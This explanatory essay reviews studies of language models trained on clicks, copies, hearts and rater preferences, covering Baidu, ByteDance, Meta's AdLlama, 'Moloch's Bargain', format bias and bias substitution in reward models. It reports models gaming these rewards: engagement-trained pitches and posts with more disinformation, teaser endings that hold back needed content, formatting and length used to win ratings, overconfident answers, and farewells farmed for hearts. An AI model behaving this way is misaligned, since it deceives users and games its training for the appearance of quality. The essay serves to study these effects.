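The main difference between assistants and recommenders is that an assistant writes the item itself, while a recommender selects from videos and posts that already exist. A recommender can encourage publishers to produce more of what it rewards, but they have to guess what that is. In 2012, YouTube was telling some creators that making their videos shorter would not help and others that making them longer would not necessarily help. Training can change an assistant's wording without relying on publishers. Experiments that train language models to win clicks test this effect more directly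 than any feed can.

The same freedom lets an assistant avoid some conflicts between accuracy and appeal. A feed with one accurate post and one appealing post has to put one of them first, but an assistant can write an accurate answer in an appealing form, such as the resignation email with a warning above it. If users copied the email just as often with the warning there, a copy reward would be the same for both versions, so the warning would have to come from some other part of the training.

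## Text generators trained to win clicks

Some chatbots suggest follow-up questions under each answer, and clicking one sends it as the user's next message. The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance have trained language models to write suggestions that get more clicks, and Meta has done the same for advertisements.

### How Baidu trains its suggestions

Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompting to Alignment*, describe the method that Baidu used in its search assistant:

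1. Baidu releases a first version of the generator and logs, for 14 days, which suggestions each user saw and which they clicked.
2. It trains a click predictor on these logs. This is a small language model that reads the user's question, the suggestions higher up the list and the suggestion itself, then estimates the probability of a click.
3. For each of 10,000 later questions, the generator writes many candidate lists of suggestions. The predictor scores them, and Baidu pairs a high-scoring list ("chosen") with a low-scoring one ("rejected").
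4. Baidu trains the generator on these pairs, has it write new candidates, and repeats the process until the predicted click-through rate stops improving much.

If users can click more than one suggestion, a list's score is the probability of at least one click. For three suggestions with click probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, that is:

score = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With probabilities of 5%, 4% and 3%, the score is 11.5%. The formula treats the clicks as independent, so three near-copies of the best suggestion would score 14.3% if the predictor gave each of them 5%, even though a user who doesn't want one probably doesn't want the others.

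The last step uses direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It minimises this loss for each pair, where c is the chosen list, r is the rejected one, and P and P₀ are their probabilities under the current and starting generators:

loss = −log logistic(β × [log(P(c) / P₀(c)) − log(P(r) / P₀(r))])

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. At the start both ratios are 1, so the function returns 0.5. The loss falls as the chosen list becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

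Baidu then compared the trained generator with the first version in a seven-day live test. It published only percentage gains in click-through rate, not the rates themselves:

| What the assistant suggests | Gain according to the predictor | Gain in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Three follow-up questions | 120% | 63% |
| About eight ways to revise a piece of creative writing | 56% | 24% |
| One question in the search box | 78% | 42% |

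The live gains are large, but only about half of what the predictor forecast. Min and colleagues explain that the predictor was trained on the first generator's suggestions, so it could not accurately score suggestions that were far more popular. This is a mild case of the effect Gao and colleagues measured, since optimisation widened the gap between the proxy and its target but real clicks still rose.

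### Why the researchers distrust raw clicks

Baidu also tried training without the predictor, treating clicked lists as chosen and unclicked lists as rejected. For follow-up questions, three different training methods lowered the predicted click-through rate by 0.5% to 1.9%. The same methods raised it by 3% to 7% for the search box, where users see only one suggestion and a click is easier to interpret. Users ignore most suggestions, including good ones, so a single missing click is weak evidence that a list was bad. A predictor averages over many similar cases, which removes much of this noise.

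However, it doesn't remove position bias. A second Baidu paper, *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives the predictor each suggestion's position so that it can account for this bias.

ByteDance dealt with position differently in its assistant Cici. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, discard every case where the user clicked the first suggestion. In the rest, they pair the clicked suggestion with one shown above it, much as Joachims and colleagues did with search results.

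Yin and colleagues also object that click predictors tend to predict clicks from the conversation rather than from the suggestion. The same prompt-level bias affects copies. Comparing two suggestions from the same conversation avoids this bias.

Users' choices still vary, so ByteDance's reward model gives each suggestion a range of plausible scores instead of a single one. The range is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that users prefer suggestion A to suggestion B is then approximately:

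P(A preferred) = logistic((m_A − m_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_A² + s_B²)))

If A's mean score is one point higher than B's and there is no uncertainty, the model gives A a 73% chance of beating B. That chance falls to 68% when both standard deviations are 1, and to 59% when both are 3. During reinforcement learning, ByteDance subtracts a penalty for a high standard deviation, so the generator gets a lower reward for suggestions with uncertain scores.

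In a week-long live test, the full system's click-through rate was 34% higher than that of a model that followed written instructions without training on clicks. Most of the gain came from simpler steps. Fine-tuning on data derived from clicked suggestions gave a 25% increase over the same model, and reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model gave a 31% increase.

The suggestions also became more useful. For 100 conversations, a language model and six human experts counted the useful suggestions in each set of three. The full system produced 0.8 more useful suggestions per set than the untrained model. Its reward combined the click-based model with several other measures of quality, and removing the click-based model reduced the improvement to 0.44. Training on clicks therefore helped users as well as ByteDance on this task.

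### What the click rewards favoured

The rewards also favoured traits that helped nobody. Baidu's predictor gave higher scores to longer suggestions, and repeated training could make the suggestions much longer. The researchers therefore paired chosen and rejected lists of similar length, so that the generator could not lower its loss just by writing more.

Repetition was a bigger problem. In the second Baidu paper, GPT-4o scored whether each suggestion differed from the user's question, the assistant's answer and the other suggestions. Training on predicted clicks alone cut this diversity score from 86 to 66 out of 100 for follow-up questions, and from 81 to 59 for creative writing. The same training raised relevance to the user's question from 81 to 91 for follow-up questions, and from 85 to 96 for creative writing.

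Baidu corrected this by adding pairs of lists with similar predicted clicks but different diversity, and marking the more varied list as preferred. It also gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in predicted clicks, and kept retraining the predictor to suit the suggestions the generator was now writing. With all three changes, diversity returned to its original level, and the reported gain in click-through rate for follow-up questions rose from 60% to 70%. Removing the diversity pairs lowered clicks slightly, so the added variety did not reduce clicks here.

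Min and colleagues report a gain of 64% when the generator was trained on only 1,000 examples, compared with 70% on 10,000. This fits premise 4, that training takes the easiest route to reward, but it doesn't show what the generator learned from those 1,000 examples.

ByteDance's reward model shows more clearly what wins clicks. It gave much higher scores to suggestions that began with commands such as "Make", "Add" or "Use". After a user asked for ten questions about computers, "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14. For another request, changing "Make it more specific" to "Make it more concrete" cut the score from 2.34 to 1.22. "Make it more engaging" scored well after almost any request, including ones for a definition of honesty for young children and an oath in Tagalog.

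These commands are highly actionable, since users can send them without adding anything or thinking about what they want. Yin and colleagues point out that the pattern reflects what Cici's users clicked, so the reward model was not simply wrong. But a generator trained on this score alone could offer "Make it more engaging" after every answer. The reward model was also less reliable on pairs from a generator that had already trained on a reward model, where reliability mattered most. It picked the clicked suggestion in only 59% of those pairs, compared with about 68% of pairs written by the original generator.

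ByteDance therefore added rewards for variety, brevity and correct format, and a penalty for text that the original generator was unlikely to write. Without that penalty, the new generator sometimes produced malformed, useless text that earned a high score.

These findings support premises 1 and 2, because the generators learned ways to win clicks that had little to do with quality. They provide little evidence about correctness, since most suggestions are questions or requests, which cannot be true or false.

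### Advertisements on Facebook

A click reward could do more damage in advertising, because an advertisement can make false claims. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text. The advertiser writes an advertisement, AdLlama offers variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run.

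Meta had unusually clean data because advertisers had long tested several of their own texts with the same image and target audience. The text was the only planned difference between the versions. Meta formed about 7 million pairs of such texts, each shown at least 2,000 times, and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. A reward model trained on these pairs picked the more-clicked text in about 57% of new pairs. A model Meta had trained to predict click-through rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

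Meta then used reinforcement learning to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also penalised length, because the model tended to write too much. After a certain point in training, the reward kept rising but the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Meta therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments.

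In early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate selected advertisements. Over ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, from about 0.7% to 13%. These advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations, which Meta interprets as a sign that they liked the suggestions.

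The experiment measured clicks and the number of variations, but not purchases or whether the text was accurate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to provide a steady signal. The extra visitors may have bought something, or they may have left because the product was not what they expected. Advertisers had to approve each text and know their own products, so they could catch many false claims, but they have less reason to reject one that brings in customers.

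The test also can't isolate the effect of actionability. Contractors and a larger model wrote the imitation model's training examples, following instructions such as "make actionable". AdLlama started from the imitation model, so both had already learned to write actionable text.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a simulated audience and checked for false claims. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each text had to be based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and the models were told to stay truthful.

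For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, commenting on both versions and choosing one as each person. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new texts for false or harmful content.

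The paper's best-known results are that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The gains are not increases in actual engagement or sales. A 7.5% gain means that the audience preferred the trained model's posts to the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The rises in false content are relative to low starting rates, as the results for text feedback show:

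| False content | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
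| Disinformation in election messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |

The test for each task used 1,024 sources. If the models wrote one text per source, Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The two sales figures also come from different training methods. With the simpler method, Llama gained 6.3 points and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%.

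Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both methods, which is stronger evidence than any single percentage. The two exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell under both methods even though the audience liked the posts more.

Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80, although the article said at least 78. A false detail like the silicone can help because it makes the pitch more specific and the buyer cannot check it, an advantage Cunningham's dishonest publishers also have.

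The simulated audience could not check the claims either, because it saw only the two texts and not the source. The experiment therefore assumes premise 3, that people can't judge correctness when they choose, and tests what follows from it. Real customers can read reviews or return a product, so some false claims would hurt the seller. The main results also compare the trained models only with untrained ones. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen texts would have shown how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the audience's choices.

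The simulation predicted human preferences well in the one case El and Zou checked. People chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. However, they only said which text would make them more likely to buy and didn't spend any money.

### Teaser endings in ChatGPT

In the Baidu system, the generator writes suggestions only after the assistant has finished its answer, so the generator can't hold back part of the answer to win a click, whereas an assistant that writes its own closing offer could.

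OpenAI has tried to reduce the offers ChatGPT makes at the end of its answers. On 3 March 2026 it released a new default model. The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), includes a sample answer about a baseball signing. The answer ends by offering to explain why the off-season "felt quieter than expected", which it calls "an interesting signal" about the sport's future. OpenAI updated the model on 16 March, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say the update "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In May, OpenAI added that the next default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

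OpenAI does not explain in the release notes where the teasers came from. Training that rewarded replies or longer conversations could produce them, but users' suspicion that OpenAI trained ChatGPT for engagement is not evidence that it did. Paid raters may have liked offers of further help, or the model may have learned the phrasing from articles and adverts on the web. OpenAI says in the announcement that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow, which could mean that it used a reward based on users' behaviour or just that staff worked through a list of complaints. The older model's sample answer to the baseball question also ends with "If you want", so the phrasing was not new in GPT-5.3 Instant.

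Many such offers are harmless. The baseball answer had already dealt with the question, and a fan might like to read more. An offer is worse when it replaces something the user needs. If an assistant tells someone with back pain that there are three warning signs they should never ignore, but only offers to list them, it has left out the most important part of the answer. A reward for replies would favour that version, because the user has to write back to get the list. A reward for copying would not favour it in the same way, since users can't copy a list the assistant hasn't written.

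## The preference for lists, bold text and length in human ratings and reward models

Premise 2 is that an assistant can attract copies and clicks without improving its answers, and formatting is an easy way to do it. Most chat products display Markdown, which turns a few typed symbols into headings, lists, links or bold text, so an assistant can restyle an answer without changing what it tells the user. Stack Overflow's count of copies couldn't separate the effect of format from that of content. Researchers who study ratings can separate the two by editing a response and checking whether people, or the reward models that stand in for them, prefer the new version.

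### Pairs that differ only in format

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested several models that developers were then using as judges. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one, and had seven small open models answer them. They selected responses that contained a given feature, such as bold text, and made a copy of each without that feature. This gave them 200 pairs per feature, with no other difference between the two versions. A judge that ignored format would choose each version half the time.

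| Judge | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% |
| Zephyr, a model trained on responses rated for four separate qualities | 37.5% | 50% |

GPT-4 Turbo also favoured emojis, links, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, each in more than 80% of pairs. Preferences varied among the other models, which suggests that they depended on the training data. Zhang and colleagues think format has less influence when raters first score particular qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of giving one overall preference. The results for lists fit that explanation, but ArmoRM's strong preference for bold text doesn't.

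The test may overstate the bias towards lists, because the researchers stripped the markers from responses that the models had written as lists. Someone writing the same answer as prose would have added linking words, so a judge could reasonably find the stripped version harder to read. Removing bold leaves normal text, so GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% for bold text is harder to justify.

In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the responses people preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160. In another dataset, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. People also tended to prefer lists, bold text and exclamation marks, though usually less than GPT-4 did. The responses also differed in content, so the longer ones may have won partly because they contained more.

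Format can outweigh content. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the response with worse content, though they don't report how often this happened. They also cite earlier work in which judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of AI judges, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

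### How a reward model learns to like lists

Zhang and colleagues then created a bias on purpose. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses, and deleted every example that contained lists or bold text. A reward model trained on the rest preferred the list version in 51% of test pairs, which is about chance. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it, and did the same with bold text.

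| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not reported |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs were enough to produce most of the increase for lists.

The experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn, because the remaining data contained no lists and every added pair favoured the response with a list. In ordinary data, responses with lists win some comparisons and lose others. The result shows how readily a reward model learns a preference when no other data contradicts it, but not that 1% of bad data would overturn a preference that thousands of other pairs support. Copy logs could have similar gaps. If very few answers about grief contain a code block, a few chance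 copies could determine how the reward model scores code blocks on that subject.

The researchers next used four reward models to train assistants based on Meta's Llama 3. For each prompt, the assistant wrote five answers, and direct preference optimization taught it to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring. The assistant already used lists and bold text often, and it used both more often after training with any of the four reward models, including the one trained on data that contained neither.

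Training in rounds, where the assistant wrote new answers after each round for the reward model to score, strengthened its bias towards lists and bold text. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the bias was about as strong as in an assistant trained in a single pass on 60,000. Later rounds increased it further, because each started from an assistant that had already moved towards answers the reward model scored highly.

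A company that trains repeatedly on users' reactions also works in rounds. But the reward model in this experiment never changed, whereas users who grew tired of lists could react differently, and a company that collected new data might notice.

### Why format is cheaper to change than content

Training can only favour a kind of answer that the assistant sometimes produces. Suppose an assistant writes a list in half of its answers to a hard question but gets the question right only 2% of the time. If training compares five of its answers, there is a 94% chance that some have lists and some don't, but only about a 10% chance that they include both a right and a wrong answer. Training would therefore provide nine or ten times as many opportunities to teach the assistant about lists as about the right answer.

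A reward model can also detect format more easily than correctness. It can recognise a list from the symbols at the start of each line, but judging whether an answer is correct takes knowledge or reasoning. Format habits also apply to more prompts than individual facts do. An assistant that learns to use lists when answering a question about exercise can use them for tax or travel too, where a fact about exercise wouldn't help. Thousands of different prompts can therefore reinforce the same habit.

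The imbalance is smaller when the assistant can answer correctly but sometimes makes mistakes. If it is right half the time, five answers are as likely to include both right and wrong ones as they are to include some with lists and some without. Training can then improve correctness quickly, provided the reward model scores the right answers higher.

### How much of the taste is human

A reward model that scores lists highly may have learned this preference from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having people and models judge the same pairs of responses. It studied lists and four other features: length, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in a pair were therefore rewrites, and the one without a list was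 in proper prose. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

Reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people's preference for it was about equally strong, so the models had learned this preference accurately. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases for lists, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance.

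The preference for lists was weaker in the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two responses had a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so a good answer without a list can beat a poor answer with one. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between responses.

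The result may not extend to every kind of question, because the pairs for lists came from short, single-sentence questions in English. A list suits a question like "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", which asks for several separate items. A list may be less useful to someone who asks why their argument fails or how to comfort a friend.

Votes from ordinary conversations show similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes shows users two responses mid-conversation and asks which they prefer. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also preferred richer formatting. 89% of these users had a degree, so they were not typical of the public. But about 60% voted three times or fewer, so a small group of enthusiasts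 did not drive the results.

The preference for length is harder to interpret than the preference for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened concise answers without adding much information. The reward models scored the longer version higher in about 60% of pairs, and their preferences differed from people's substantially more on length than on lists. The longer answers in Scale AI's conversations may well have contained more information. A possible explanation for both results is that people like length when it brings extra content, while padding also raises reward models' scores somewhat.

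### When a list helps the reader

A list helps when the content consists of separate items, such as the ingredients of a recipe or steps to carry out in order. It can also make mistakes easier to find. In the student's proof, numbered steps let the assistant point to step 3 and the student go straight to the bad division.

Lists work less well when the answer depends on how the items relate to one another. Suppose someone with £2,000 to spare asks whether to pay off a credit card, build up savings or put more into a pension. A list could give each option a heading and two true advantages without telling the reader what to do. More useful advice would be to pay off the card first, because its interest costs more than savings would earn, unless an employer will match the pension payment. A list can look complete without that reason and exception, but readers would probably notice if they were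 missing from prose.

That answer is flawed because it leaves out the reasoning. A better list could rank the options and give a reason for each, but a rater who rewards the look of a list will reward both versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that a general preference for lists could lead to formulaic answers that fail to convey arguments better suited to prose. Their study measured which answers people preferred but didn't test how well people understood them.

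Adults understood AHRQ's health materials better when the materials were highly actionable. This is only indirect evidence about how explicit steps affect understanding, because they are just one of the seven items in the actionability score.

### How leaderboards adjust for style

Companies use public leaderboards to advertise their models, so they have a reason to match the style voters prefer. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* linked this to the model's distinctive lists and line breaks, and to the number of requests Claude refused. A year later, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to win human preference. Willison (2025) quotes the site's complaint that Meta "should have made it clearer" what this version was.

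Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site adjusts its ranking. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength for each AI model in place of a score for each answer. The adjusted version adds a term for each feature of style:

P(A wins) = logistic(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths. The four z terms measure how much the answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The g terms measure how much each difference affects votes, and the regression estimates them together with the strengths.

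For length, the site divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. An extra 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02).

Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes, and its answers are usually twice as long, so z₁ is one third. The logarithm of A's odds of winning is about 0.58. If g₁ is 1.2, length contributes 0.4 (1.2 × ⅓), leaving about 0.18. The regression would then predict that A wins only 54% of votes when the answers are equally long. The regression can estimate g₁ because it uses votes between many pairs of models, including votes where the model that usually writes less wrote the longer answer.

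Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Scale AI uses a similar regression with slightly different features. Adjusting for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Adjusting for Markdown moved OpenAI's o3, which often sent plain text, from ninth to fifth. Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, because its users tended to prefer slower-loading responses. The company suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, which would fit the GPT-4o experiment on delays.

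The adjustment for length can overcorrect. If better answers need more words, a regression that attributes their success to length will underrate the models that write them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better. Only an experiment that varied length at random could separate the effect of length from that of quality.

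The site, now called Arena, still adjusts for style, and its *FAQ* (2026) lists style control among the uses of its ranking model. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes an extension that also covers emojis and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the unadjusted ranking the default for AI search in August 2025, because style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat. The changelog also records corrections added in May 2026 for two biases in votes collected during ongoing conversations: users favoured the response on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the earlier responses.

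Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, also ranks models by behaviour, using signals that include file downloads and retries. A download is much like a copy, since the user takes something away to use. Such measures can go wrong. Until September 2026, another signal, steerability, gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge, so getting something right the first time also counts.

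### Correcting the reward model

An adjusted leaderboard changes how people compare finished models. To change what an assistant learns, a developer has to correct the reward model.

The simplest approach is to delete every example with the unwanted format. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of their pairs to remove lists and bold text this way. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71% to 64%.

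They had more success with a reward model that gives each response two scores, one for quality and one for format. During training, the two scores together have to predict which response people preferred. For lists, the researchers added this second loss:

format loss = |correlation(quality score, number of list items)| − correlation(format score, number of list items)

The first term penalises a quality score that rises or falls with the number of list items. The second rewards a format score that tracks that number closely. The format score captures the preference for lists, so a developer can train the assistant on the quality score alone.

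The best version reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%, and accuracy on difficult comparisons stayed at about 72%. Bold text was harder to correct because fewer than 2% of responses contained it, so most training batches had too few examples to estimate a correlation. The researchers solved this by grouping the pairs that contained the format and skipping the format loss for the rest.

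Bharadwaj and colleagues further trained a reward model on invented counterexamples, a method they call counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as vagueness or jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the other response as the preferred one. After this training, the model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness, 17.1 points on jargon and 3.4 points on length.

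The same correction made the reward models worse at predicting people's choices about lists, and their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. This happened because the models had already matched people's preference for lists, and the correction taught them to resist it. Their disagreement with people also rose, from 40.6% to 44.4%, on responses that agreed too much with the user.

A developer correcting a reward model's format bias has to choose a target. Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% preference as the goal when the content is the same, which assumes that format should never count. If people find lists easier to read, a reward model at 50% gives no credit for something they value. Matching human raters instead would preserve their preference for lists, even on questions where the list hides missing reasoning.

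### When one correction creates another bias

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not format bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, followed this problem through to a trained assistant. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a public reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

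corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. The results for the strongest penalty were as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the assistant stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
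| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the assistant also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a less reliable sign that it was right. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty is the likely cause.

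Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers well. When the assistant can no longer earn reward by writing more, it can still earn some by sounding sure. This explains the higher confidence well, but the fall in accuracy may also have another cause, since a small model that writes less has fewer words in which to work out an answer. The experiment penalised length, and a penalty on lists might not have the same side effects.

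A penalty on length could also favour answers that tell users they are right. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the assistant did not become significantly more likely to give in to users.

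Standard tests of reward models can miss this kind of substitution. They measure how a reward model scores a fixed set of answers, but training moves the assistant towards answers that may not be in that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof changes only the starting assistant and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same. The test results stay identical, but the correction can succeed, shift the bias elsewhere or directly make answers worse.

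The remedy is to train an assistant with the corrected reward and measure its other habits as well as its quality. An alternative that takes less computation is to have the assistant write many answers, select the highest-scoring one and check what kind of answer it is. None of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all the evidence needed to show that it worked. Twelve did report better results from a trained assistant or from selected answers, and some of those may well have worked.

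The researchers also rechecked a published method for removing length bias. Across all the answers in one test, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than their original bias towards longer ones. The comparison within prompts matters more because training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. A developer who corrected a copy reward using averages across all prompts could make the same mistake with code blocks.

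### From choosing to copying

Raters in these studies chose between responses but did not have to use their choice. A rater who sees two answers side by side can easily compare their formatting, while someone using an assistant normally sees only one. Raters may also choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, but a person who wants something to paste may prefer the shorter one, as the programmers in RealHumanEval did when they asked for code without explanations.

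Some formatting could discourage copying. Markdown marks bold text with asterisks, which can end up in the copied text. Someone who wants to send a message may then have to delete them, or may choose not to copy the message at all. So raters' preference for bold text is weak evidence that bold text would be copied more often.

Code blocks are the format most relevant to copying, but these studies barely cover them. Neither the seven features Zhang and colleagues examined nor the four in Arena's original adjustment included code blocks. Scale AI counted all Markdown elements together, so its figures don't isolate the effect of code blocks, and only about 12% of its prompts were about coding.

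The ease of changing format applies more directly to copy- and click-based rewards, because it depends on the assistant and not on who judges its answers. An assistant only has to write a short marker above and below text to put it in a code block.

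## What models learned when trained on live user reactions

Premise 4 is that models learn the easiest way to earn reward. Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have described training models on live user reactions, and their accounts can be used to test this premise. Some of them include shortcuts that the training produced. The signals are similar to copying because each records what a user did after seeing a particular response.

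### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart. Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models. One predicted hearts, one predicted which answers paid annotators would find more helpful, and one penalised unsafe answers. For each prompt, the Llama model wrote four answers and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

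The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried three weights on hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
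| Safety violations in Meta's tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller increase of 9.7% is 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts. The true intervals are therefore probably wider, and the 9.7% increase is less certain than it looks.

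Meta says helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores can be interpreted. If Meta reports the scores on their original scale, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the untrained version's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable but moderate loss. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights.

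The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answer length changed by no more than 2%, partly because Meta had checked beforehand that the heart model gave long answers little advantage.

The assistant also began to say goodbye too often, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". People tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes responded to gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts were about half as likely as before to end an answer with a follow-up question.

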